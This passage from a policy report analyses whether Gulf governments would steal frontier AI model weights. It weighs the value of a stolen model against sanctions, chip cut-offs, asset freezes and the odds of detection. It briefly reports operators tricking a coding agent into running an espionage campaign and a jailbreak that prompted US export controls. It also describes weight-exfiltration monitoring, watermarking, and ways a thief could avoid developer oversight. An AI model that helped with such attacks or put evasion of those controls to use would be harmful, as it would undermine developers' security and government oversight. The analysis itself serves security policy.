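Every chip running a stolen model is unavailable for lawful work. A customer also gets much more than the weights. OpenAI's contracts with Abu Dhabi include help from its engineers, its agent platform and joint development, and the customer moves to newer models as they come out. A government that stole the weights would have to build the surrounding tools itself, could not ask the developer why the model fails at some task, and would have to steal again to get an update.

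Secrecy would be a greater handicap, because the economic benefits of AI come mostly from wide use, and a government would have to give up most of them to hide the theft. ADNOC says that more than 97 per cent of its employees with ChatGPT Enterprise use it. In *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), published by the Emirati state news agency WAM, OpenAI's regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, argues that giving staff AI tools makes organisations more productive. A state could not give a stolen model to 40,000 employees and expect the theft to stay secret. It also could not sell the model's services abroad, although a G42 executive says the UAE wants to "export intelligence" as it has exported energy.

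That leaves uses that a small, trusted group can handle, such as spying, military planning, hacking and weapons research. Even in this work, a stolen model adds little to routine document analysis, which an open-weight model can do on a closed government network. Stolen weights are most useful when the work needs the strongest model and the developer would refuse to help.

### Models that developers withhold

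Hacking is the best example. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had autonomously found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The company restricted the model to organisations in a cyber-defence programme, Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A Gulf intelligence service outside the programme could not have bought it from Anthropic.

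Even if a Gulf intelligence service could buy access to a model, the developer could monitor how it was used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations that September, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic could see what they were doing because they were using the model through its service. If they had run the weights on their own machines, Anthropic could not have monitored them, and the victims would have had to discover the attacks themselves. The UAE's record of covert hacking through DarkMatter suggests that its security services might value the ability to avoid such monitoring.

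Open-weight models offer the same privacy lawfully, but they are weaker. In another part of the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 tried to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open model at 24 per cent. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the gap was due to its weaker ability.

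Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the testers had switched off the safeguards around the American models, so the results overstate what ordinary customers could do with them. But the comparison suits a theft, because a thief would also run the model without the company's filters. The gap between 20 and none is a fair indication of how much having the weights could help a state attack well-defended targets. The gap comes from a single test, though, and the two institutes gave Kimi K3's overall score a wide margin of error.

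A stolen hacking model may also lose its value unevenly. Once developers give defenders the same model, the defenders find and repair the flaws the thief hoped to use. In 2025, for instance, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database software, and it was repaired before attackers could exploit it. But an intelligence service that broke into a rival's network during the model's first months might stay there long after open models had caught up, so the gain from a few months' advantage could last for years. The table assumes a steady decline and leaves this out.

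Not every Gulf government wants to attack well-defended targets. Those that do can buy commercial spyware and hire experienced hackers, so they would gain only what the model added to these. This part of V is still the hardest to dismiss, because neither contracting for a model nor downloading one fully substitutes for stealing the weights.

### The June 2026 directive

The other reason a state might want its own copy of a model is that it could lose access. That risk was largely theoretical until 2026, when Washington cut off foreign users of a leading American model without warning.

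On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had safeguards that blocked or diverted risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted government cyber defenders and research partners, according to AM.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

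On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring it to get a licence before providing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

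The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards, that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, that the demonstration had exposed a few minor flaws it already knew about, and that by the same standard Washington could halt every new model in the industry. It called the order a misunderstanding but complied.

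Negotiations took more than two weeks. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign staff. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days by Compliance Week's count, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

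Gulf customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, three days after it became available to them. Sessions in progress ended with an error, new ones switched to Opus 4.8 or another default, and companies that reached the model through large cloud platforms were cut off at the same time. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, as did other developers' products. Gulf governments probably lost nothing from the withdrawal of Mythos 5, since so few organisations had it. Reports of the episode do not single out any Gulf institution, and the direct harm to the region was most likely slight.

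Governments worried about how easily it had happened. The Commerce Department published no criteria and at first exempted no allies, so the UAE's favoured status in the chip rules would not have helped. Keeping the weights in Abu Dhabi would not have helped either, because the licence requirement also covered transfers within a foreign country. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

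### Is a stolen copy good insurance?

A stolen copy would have kept working through all 18 days of June's interruption. This is the best argument that revocable access makes possession more attractive, but its strength depends on how much the copy would have saved. If Washington imposed a similar interruption once every two years, and the frontier model were worth $500 million a month more to the host than the models it could still use, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.6 months × $500 million, or $150 million a year. An open-weight fallback that made up half the difference would reduce that to $75 million. A sensible government would not risk its relationship with the United States for savings of that size.

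A long break with Washington would do far more damage, but a stolen copy would be poor protection against it. If open models catch up in six months, a copy taken a year before the break would be no better than an open model by the time the host needed it. To stay protected, the host would have to steal a new model every few months. If each theft carried a 10 per cent chance of blame, four thefts would carry a 34 per cent chance of being blamed at least once, and the break might never happen. The host could use open-weight models, which keep improving, without that risk.

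The reactions to the directive support the same conclusion. The day after the letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that it advertised as available across borders. Analysts who criticised the ban expected countries to turn to other suppliers, and none of them predicted theft. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that states may choose Chinese AI, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, says that "no country can suddenly announce a ban" on the use of open models. In late July G42 joined an alliance for open models started by Nvidia. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said, "Frontier open models are essential," as quoted by Combs (2026) in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*.

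CEPA's point is too strong. Governments cannot recall weights that someone has already downloaded, but they can restrict the supply of new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, and that Beijing could also hold back later generations. They advise states to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, and enough machines to run them, rather than count on downloading them later. If both governments closed the supply, the host's fallback would stop improving and a stolen frontier model would keep its lead for longer, moving from the table's six-month row towards its 24-month row.

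GPS is a partial comparison. The United States long degraded the civilian signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, and Russia and China also built their own. Woodward and Rogoyski use the case to argue that assurances from the state in control are never fully credible. Europe dealt with that problem lawfully and at great expense, but it could not have quickly copied a satellite constellation. Its choice is therefore weak evidence of what a state would do if it could copy a file instead of building its own system.

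Open-weight models are therefore a less risky safeguard against losing access to frontier models than stealing weights, at least for administration, business and most defensive security work. They are not adequate for a government that expects to need the strongest hacking tools in a crisis, or believes it will soon be permanently shut out.

### Would guaranteed access help?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee would reduce the part of V that comes from a Gulf government's fear of being cut off. If that fear accounted for 1 billion of the 5 billion dollars in the starting case, and the government thought the promise 70 per cent reliable, V would fall to 4.3 billion dollars and the chance of blame needed to deter theft would fall from 60 to about 51 per cent. The guarantee would not reduce the demand for a model without safeguards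 or supervision.

A developer cannot guarantee continued service alone. Anthropic had every commercial reason to keep its customers in June, but the U.S. government's order overrode its contracts. Inception42's five-year agreement with OpenAI would give it no more protection. Washington would have to make the promise, and its existing framework with the UAE seems to be mainly about other things. The UAE Embassy describes the 2025 partnership as a benchmark for securing models, chips and data and a way of encouraging investment, but does not mention a right to continued service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company launched its programme for foreign governments "in coordination with the U.S. government", which reassures Washington more than Abu Dhabi.

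A useful guarantee would be specific. It could set a notice period, keep an older model available during a dispute, and let a trusted partner keep using the new one while officials investigated a flaw. During the June interruption, Anthropic's customers could still use an older model, Opus 4.8, which made the interruption much easier to bear.

The guarantee should also lapse if the host steals weights, because an unconditional promise would take away one of Washington's penalties. With this condition, the guarantee would make theft less valuable, since the host would already have secure access, and more damaging to the host, which would lose that access. Washington would still have to persuade the host that it would honour the promise, which is harder after June. US officials would almost certainly keep the power to suspend service for national security reasons, so a nervous ruler might put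 little trust in the guarantee.

### If AI progress speeds up

Faster progress could raise or lower the value of a stolen model, because it makes a lead of a few months larger but shortens the time for which any given model is the best. Suppose frontier models improve by g units of ability a month, and open models follow T months behind. A model stolen on release day starts gT units ahead of the open models, and its lead shrinks steadily to nothing over T months, so its total advantage is gT² ÷ 2. If progress doubles in speed and the lag stays the same, the total doubles. If the lag also halves, the total falls to half its original value.

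The second case is plausible if progress comes from methods that spread quickly through published research and open models. The first is more likely if the leading companies use their own models to do research and keep the best ones to themselves. Developers were already restricting access to some models in 2026, and several have reportedly given the US government a say in who may use their most advanced systems. The more common these restrictions become, the less a Gulf government can lawfully rent and the more a stolen copy is worth.

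Even a ruler who thought his survival depended on having the best model would need chips to use it for research. The 35,000 advanced chips that Washington approved for G42 in 2025 are about a third of the 100,000-chip cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the working unit of frontier development in 2026, and the largest American site has about 550,000. G42 would have to split its chips between running the stolen model and running experiments, while competing with rivals that had more chips and newer models. The much larger quota reported for the campus would narrow that gap, but only if Washington kept approving the deliveries.

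## What Gulf governments would stand to lose

If Washington caught a Gulf government with stolen weights, that government's loss would depend on what American officials and companies decided to withdraw. This loss is L in the break-even condition, and the examples so far have set it between 2 and 200 billion dollars without explaining those figures. L would consist mainly of the value of American military protection, the supply of advanced chips, and the money that Gulf states keep in the United States.

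### What the United States has promised

No Gulf monarchy has a treaty that obliges the United States to defend it, as NATO members do. Presidents have instead made promises on their own authority, and the wording differs by country.

The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a title only India had held before. According to the July 2026 chip rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the two governments also concluded a framework agreement to help their forces work together and expand defence trade. Neither the title nor an agreement of that kind commits American troops to fight for the UAE.

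Qatar has the most strongly worded US security commitment in the Gulf. On 1 October 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, President Trump signed an executive order under which the United States treats any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security. The order promises a response, including military action if necessary. But it binds only the executive branch, and Trump or any successor can revoke it unilaterally.

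Saudi Arabia had wanted a treaty with the United States, but in November 2025 it settled for a Strategic Defense Agreement, which the Trump administration made without a Senate vote, and the status of major non-NATO ally. Qatar has held that status since 2022. The status gives a country easier access to American military equipment but does not guarantee its defence, and a president can end it after giving Congress thirty days' notice.

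A president could therefore drop all these commitments without breaking a treaty or winning a vote. This makes a threat to withdraw them easy to carry out, but it also makes the commitments less valuable to Gulf rulers.

American forces and weapons protect these countries from day to day. American troops use Al Dhafra Air Base near Abu Dhabi, Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia and Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the region. A president can withdraw aircraft and missile batteries within days or weeks. In 2021 the United States removed its most advanced missile defences from Prince Sultan while the Houthis in Yemen were still attacking Saudi Arabia.

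The Gulf states also own American air-defence systems, which they would keep but which would need American interceptors and spare parts to remain useful. The State Department licenses most of that trade. The law firm Steptoe (2026) points out that the State Department has not matched the Commerce Department's recent relaxation of export rules for the UAE, so its arms-export rules still apply in full.

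Replacing American military protection would take years. The UAE ordered French fighter jets in 2021 and South Korean air-defence missiles in 2022, and Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025. These deals would soften a break with Washington, but none of these partners could provide early-warning satellites and aircraft carriers on the American scale.

### What the Iran war changed

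The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. Data centres were among the first targets, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Iranian strikes knocked Amazon's sites in Bahrain and the UAE offline in early March, and Reuters found that the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, although Bahrain hosts the US Navy's regional headquarters.

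The war may have made the Gulf states more dependent on the United States. A country under missile attack needs interceptors at once and cannot wait for a Korean factory to make them. Emirati planners are now adding interceptors and jamming equipment to their data-centre designs. The war also brought Abu Dhabi and Washington formally closer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists Emirati support for the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, among the reasons the Commerce Department upgraded the UAE's export status in July.

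On another reading, the war damaged faith in American protection. Gulf officials had hoped that data centres full of American technology would give Washington a reason to defend them. Instead, according to Just Security, they were left with the fallout of a "U.S.-led war of choice". By early summer, Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated with the United States. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, told Reuters that the conflict was an "economic earthquake" for states that had presented themselves as safe havens.

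The disagreement is mainly about whether American forces prevent attacks or attract them. The yearly value of American protection is the expected damage from attacks without it minus the expected damage with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious attack would cost the UAE $200 billion without American help and $60 billion with it. Protection would then be worth having unless the alliance made an attack more than about 3.3 times as likely.

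| Chance of a serious attack each year with American protection | Chance without it | Value of protection each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $14bn |
| 10% | 5% | $4bn |
| 20% | 5% | −$2bn |

In the last row, the bases attract so much fire that the UAE would be better off without them. Iran did fire at countries that host Americans, which gives that row some support. But the UAE has enemies of its own. It has a long-running dispute with Iran over three islands, and the Houthis struck Abu Dhabi in January 2022 over the UAE's part in the Yemen war. If the Americans left, the UAE would still be close to Iran and would have fewer interceptors.

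Abu Dhabi's conduct also suggests that it values the protection. Months into the war, it accepted a closer relationship with Washington and kept building an American data centre near an American base. The first two rows therefore seem more likely than the third, and the war probably deepened dependence for now. But it may also have led Gulf rulers to expect the protection to end sooner, which would weaken deterrence.

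### What the July 2026 rule allows

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sorts countries into groups that determine what they can buy without a licence. From 2023 exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, among many others, though the default for most applications was approval, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

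On 14 July 2026 the bureau published a rule, in force since 10 July, that took the UAE out of two groups, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missile technology (D:4). It moved the country to Country Group A:5, which includes Washington's closest export-control partners. Countries in A:5 do not normally need licences for AI chips, so the move alone would have freed every buyer in the UAE. The bureau prevented that by writing a separate licence requirement for the UAE, with exemptions for approved entities:

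- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

A shipment is exempt only if its final recipient and everyone who will use the chips are on the list. The state-owned companies ADNOC and Mubadala are not on it, so they would need licences to import such chips themselves. Anthropic is not on it either. Officials have promised only to look favourably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company. Other companies can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, has thirty days to decide.

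Just Security describes G42's new position as "near-unfettered access" and writes that companies like it can now buy millions of chips. The rule sets no limit on quantity, and the security conditions that Commerce attached to the 2025 licences no longer cover new shipments. But most buyers in the UAE still need licences. The National Law Review corrects press reports that called military goods and AI chips licence-free for the country, noting that Commerce must approve each commercial recipient by name. Approved entities also remain subject to separate controls on dangerous uses and users.

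G42's access also ends on 6 April 2027, according to the published rule, which has the same date in both places where it appears. Steptoe gives that date too, but *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 April. The approvals for Emirati government agencies and the American companies have no end date.

The bureau could withdraw any of these approvals quickly. It put the July rule into effect four days before publishing it, because American export-control law exempts such rules from the usual advance notice and public comment. An amendment removing G42 or the Emirati government from the list could take effect the same way.

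### The November rule and Saudi Arabia

A second rule, aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Commerce does not decide alone what the Gulf can buy.

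Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The rule also covers G42 and the other approved entities, so it closes part of a gap that Just Security noticed in July, when the licence conditions limiting Chinese customers' access to Emirati data centres stopped applying to new shipments.

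The November rule changes little for the UAE's own purchases. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a licence requirement for the UAE among the new measures, while The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the July treatment as preserved. Both descriptions are defensible. The July requirement for the most advanced chips relied on a worldwide control from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce was enforcing only for some countries. The November rule abolished that control, so Commerce had to write a separate requirement for the UAE. Approved entities are still exempt, and officials will presume approval of everyone else's licence applications.

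The rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which would have required licences to send the weights of certain advanced models abroad. Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control. OpenAI therefore doesn't generally need a licence for the weights to place a model in Abu Dhabi, although Commerce could still require one by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. The removal hardly affects L, because the control mainly governed what developers exported.

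Saudi Arabia has no list of approved entities. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule restores the older licence requirements for the country groups that include Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Humain once spoke of receiving 600,000 chips over three years. The United States approved far fewer in November 2025, and at least some of those arrived the next month.

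Washington can stop chip supplies to Saudi Arabia by leaving an application unanswered. The kingdom has fewer chips to lose than its plans imply, but Just Security expects it to ask for the treatment the UAE received, and stealing model weights would end its hope of getting it.

### Why an expiring permission works like a deposit

Washington could end G42's approval more easily than the UAE's A:5 status, which officials would have to decide to withdraw. G42's approval ends on 6 April unless the Commerce Department acts, so a suspicious official could let it lapse.

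Under the rule's introductory explanation, G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, which suggests that becoming U.S. companies would spare them from applying. But the binding text contains no such exception. It provides only that the approval expires unless the bureau gives further notice, so even an American G42 would seem to need Commerce to act.

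Nobody knows what becoming American would involve. Export-control lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition. The condition could mean registering the company in an American state, selling a majority stake, or putting the sensitive parts under a separate American-controlled board. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, and Bloomberg reported in September that the company had held exploratory talks about selling a majority. One of G42's main products is computing power that foreign governments can use without coming under American law. A majority sale would undermine that product, because American investigators with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever it is stored.

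The threat of losing US approval for G42 deters a host government from theft only if behaving well makes renewal more likely. Suppose the approval is worth $10 billion to the host, and G42 has a 90 per cent chance of renewal if the host behaves and a 10 per cent chance if Washington blames the host for theft. Being blamed then costs the host an expected $8 billion, or 80 per cent of the approval's value. If G42 has only a 60 per cent chance of renewal even when the host behaves, because Washington wants more money or a new Congress dislikes the deal, the expected cost of being blamed falls to $5 billion.

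How far the deadline restrains the UAE therefore depends on why Washington set it. EnterpriseAM reports three possible reasons: to give Washington an exit if American technology reaches China, to gain something it can trade for Emirati investment, or to obtain a government stake in G42 like the one it took in Intel. Only the first ties renewal mainly to how the UAE handles American technology. Under the other two, the UAE might expect to win renewal by offering investment or a stake in G42. If it believed such an offer would also excuse a theft, the deadline would do little to deter it.

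Chips already delivered weaken the threat of a cutoff, because Washington can't easily take them back. Suppose G42 receives 100,000 chips a year, the number it once sought, and each chip lasts four years and earns the UAE $10,000 a year more than the next best use of the money. After four years G42 has 400,000 working chips, and the UAE gains $4 billion a year. If Washington then stops supplies, 100,000 chips wear out each year and aren't replaced. The UAE loses $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second, $3 billion in the third and $4 billion in every year after that.

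| How the host values each year compared with the one before | Loss if only new supplies stop | Loss if installed chips stopped too |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $31bn | $36bn |
| 70% | $5.9bn | $9.3bn |

The delivered chips reduce Washington's leverage by about a seventh if the host is patient, but by more than a third if the host doubts the partnership will last. G42 also has a reason to buy as many chips as it can before April, since the rule does not limit the number. When the rule appeared in July, only a first batch of unknown size had reached the company, so the delivered chips had probably reduced that leverage only slightly.

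The chips already in place matter more for stolen weights than for G42's business in general. A stolen model might be worth having for a year, but the chips to run it last much longer. Cutting off new chips would therefore make it harder for the host to run later models but do little to stop it from using the stolen one.

Washington keeps some influence over chips after delivery. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if a data centre begins to use them for restricted Chinese customers. Data centres that already served such customers have ninety days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) quotes earlier guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers, in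 which the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". The wording implies that officials think they could order such operators to stop. A government that had already stolen a model might ignore the order, but its chips would gradually fail without American parts and software.

A chip embargo would differ from an oil embargo, in which a few producers can cut off supply. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written before the war, points out that AI computing depends on several separate chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. The Gulf states control the energy and the land, and the United States controls the best chips and much of the software. China sells weaker chips with fewer conditions, which limits the harm an American cut-off would do to the Gulf states.

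### Money in America

The largest sum in the relationship is the UAE's pledge, made in March 2025, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would be $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual economic output, so the pledge is best treated as an ambition. The Trump administration apparently had doubts too, since it reportedly approved the first large chip sales only after pressing the UAE to make good on its pledges. In July 2026 the UAE reaffirmed its commitments, including one to match its domestic data-centre construction with investment in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department's announcement gave no figure for money already spent.

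Money that the UAE has promised to invest in the United States but has not yet spent is not part of what it would stand to lose. If relations broke down, Abu Dhabi would keep the money and the United States would lose the investment. The pledge therefore gives the UAE some influence over Washington, which has influence over the UAE through the Emirati money already in America.

The US Commerce Department puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, though the figure almost certainly includes shares, bonds and property as well as the lasting business stakes the term normally covers. A president can use emergency economic powers to freeze a foreign government's assets by executive order, with immediate effect. A freeze delays the use of the money but does not destroy it. If the UAE values a dollar next year at 90 cents today and the frozen assets grow by 5 per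 cent a year, a one-year freeze reduces their worth to the UAE by 5.5 per cent (0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945). On $1 trillion, that is a loss of $55 billion, and a three-year freeze would bring the loss to about $156 billion.

A ruler planning a theft could move his money out first, but selling hundreds of billions of dollars of American assets would attract attention. Smaller penalties are also possible. Egan and colleagues note that companies on the July list will have to make fewer mandatory filings to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. A company removed from the list would lose that benefit too.

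Gulf funds could invest elsewhere, and to some extent already do. MGX recently put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum-computing firm Pasqal. But Europe has no equivalent of the leading American AI laboratories, and the UAE already owns stakes in three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

A government with such a stake would lower the value of its own shares by copying the company's main asset, but the loss would be small. Suppose that the UAE owned 2 per cent of a laboratory worth $500 billion, and that news of a theft cut the laboratory's value by 5 per cent, or $25 billion. The UAE would lose only $0.5 billion. For this loss alone to cancel the $2.4 billion gain in the starting case, the theft would have to cut the laboratory's value by $120 billion.

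A secret theft would not affect the share price unless the host passed the model to a competitor, so most of this loss depends on the theft being discovered. Owning stakes in several laboratories may also reduce the loss, since customers who left one might go to another. The stakes become a serious deterrent if Washington would freeze them, or if all three companies would stop serving the Gulf after a theft from one.

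### How large the loss could be

These figures give a rough range for the UAE's L. They depend on invented inputs, so the differences between the penalties are more informative than the exact amounts.

The mildest plausible penalty is for Commerce to let G42's approval lapse and make it apply for licences, delaying its data centres by a year. Valuing years as before, a year's delay costs the host a tenth of the value of whatever it has already paid for. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE's one gigawatt at $30 billion. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in 2025 would need about 100 megawatts of capacity, worth about $3 billion at that price. The loss would be $0.3 billion if the delay affected only those chips, or $3 billion if it held up the first gigawatt. Washington could also sanction individuals, which might hurt a ruling family by more than the money lost.

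A complete end to new chips for G42 would cost the UAE between about $6 billion and $31 billion, depending on how many years ahead it looks. The figure would be higher if American tenants left and their buildings stood empty. It would be lower if data centres in the UAE turned out to be poor investments anyway, which the war has made more likely. According to calculations published in Just Security, a six-month construction delay, a 10 per cent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year would together push returns in the UAE below those in the United States.

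A full rupture would add a freeze on Emirati assets and the loss of American protection. The freeze would cost $55 billion if it lasted one year and $156 billion if it lasted three. In the earlier table, protection is worth between −$2 billion and $14 billion a year, which comes to between −$18 billion and $126 billion over time for a patient host. With $31 billion for chips, the total is between $68 billion and $313 billion. This excludes the loss of any foreign engineers who left. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country.

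The last column of the table shows how likely punishment would have to be to cancel the host's gain if open models take a year to catch up with the stolen one. In that case, the stolen model is worth about $1.7 billion, and the expected gain from trying to steal it is about $0.74 billion.

| Penalty | Range for L | Chance of punishment needed to deter (d × r) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow sanctions | $0.3bn to $3bn | 25% at the upper end; at the lower end, nothing deters |
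| Chip cut-off | $6bn to $31bn | 2% to 13% |
| Full rupture | $68bn to $313bn | About 0.2% to 1% |

Narrow sanctions would probably not deter the theft of a model this valuable, since Washington would have to detect, blame and punish the host at least one time in four. A chip cut-off would deter it at a much lower probability, and a full rupture would deter it at almost any probability. The gain would have to be far larger than this to justify even a 1 or 2 per cent risk of rupture, although it is uncertain whether Washington would go that far against a partner whose bases and money it needs. If the weights are worth the original $5 billion, the expected gain rises to $2.4 billion, and the minimum chance of punishment at which a chip cut-off deters theft is between 8 and 41 per cent.

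The balance would be different for Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Saudi Arabia has received few chips and still has to request each new batch, so a cut-off would mostly reduce its future growth, and a freeze or a loss of air defence would matter more. Qatar has the least to lose in chips and probably the most in protection. It is small and hosts the largest American base in the region, and its strongest promise from Washington is an order that a president can quickly revoke.

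## How likely Washington would be to detect a theft and blame the host

No penalty would deter a Gulf government that was sure it would not be caught. This report has so far assumed a single number for d, the chance that Washington concludes the host was guilty. For Washington to reach that conclusion, someone has to notice that the weights have left the data centre, or notice later that somebody is using a copy. Investigators then have to identify the thief, and officials have to be confident enough in that finding to act on it.

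Some invented figures show how the steps combine. If there is a 40 per cent chance that someone notices the copying and a 35 per cent chance that someone notices the later use, the chance that someone notices at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.65, or 61 per cent. If investigators then identify the host four times in five, and officials accept the finding four times in five, d is 0.61 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 39 per cent. Even if nobody saw the weights leave, d would still be about 22 per cent because someone might notice the later use, but it would be zero if investigators could not identify the host.

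### Noticing that the weights have left

The developer's security staff and the American company that operates the machines are best placed to notice a theft. They would have to catch the copying itself, since the original weights would still be there afterward. Patel and colleagues, who supported the Gulf deals, called sudden spikes in outgoing data a "tell-tale sign" of theft. They wanted operators to monitor and limit every channel that could carry weights, record what happens in and around the building, and accept unannounced inspections. They also recommended constant contact with American and Emirati intelligence. That contact would help against a Chinese spy, but if the host government were the thief, it would learn what the security staff knew.

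Security specialists have since proposed much stricter rules. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which it compares to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Its main protection is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. At one megabyte a second, a four-terabyte file would take about 46 days to get out, which would give the operator time to notice.

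Thiergart and colleagues also propose that operators account for outgoing data and look for unusual patterns in it. Two cleared people would have to be present in the protected area at all times, and staff would escort anyone else who entered and log what they did. The chips would detect tampering and provide remote proof that they were genuine and running approved software. This would be especially useful in the Gulf because a developer in California could check the proof without trusting anyone at the site.

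However, the rules are a preliminary draft that nobody has to follow, and the task force behind them aims to make such security possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's commercial AI chips fall short. The rules also forbid any connection between the protected network and the outside world, so a data centre that answers customers' questions from across the region could not fully comply. Guards must answer alarms within minutes, but in Abu Dhabi the police responding to a serious incident would work for the host government.

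The public record does not show which of these measures the American tenants in Abu Dhabi have adopted. Just Security argues that the US government has less visibility, legal authority and freedom of manoeuvre in the Gulf now that new chip shipments no longer carry the 2025 security conditions, and that this may make it harder to protect weights from theft. Before the 2025 deals, officials were considering a different approach. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had opened its Validated End User programme to data centres, so that foreign sites meeting security standards could get chips more easily. Washington might also have required on-site reviews and regular reports, which would have given American officials a routine reason to visit the sites.

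The operators still have commercial reasons to protect the weights, but a company that discovered a breach might prefer not to tell Washington. European rules may make it harder to keep quiet. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That would speed up news of a theft only if the company had noticed it.

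### Noticing that someone is using a copy

Once the copy is running on the host's own machines, the developer can no longer see what anyone does with it. The developer could still recognise its model if it could put questions to the copy. It could plant a mark in advance, for instance by training the model to give odd, prearranged answers to a few secret questions. If an unrelated model had one chance in a thousand of giving each answer, three matches would happen by accident about once in a billion trials. The developer could also compare the suspect model's answers with the original's over many questions, looking for shared mistakes and habits. Resemblance is weaker evidence than a mark, because a model distilled from the original, lawfully or not, would also resemble it. A thief could also retrain the copy, which might erode either kind of evidence.

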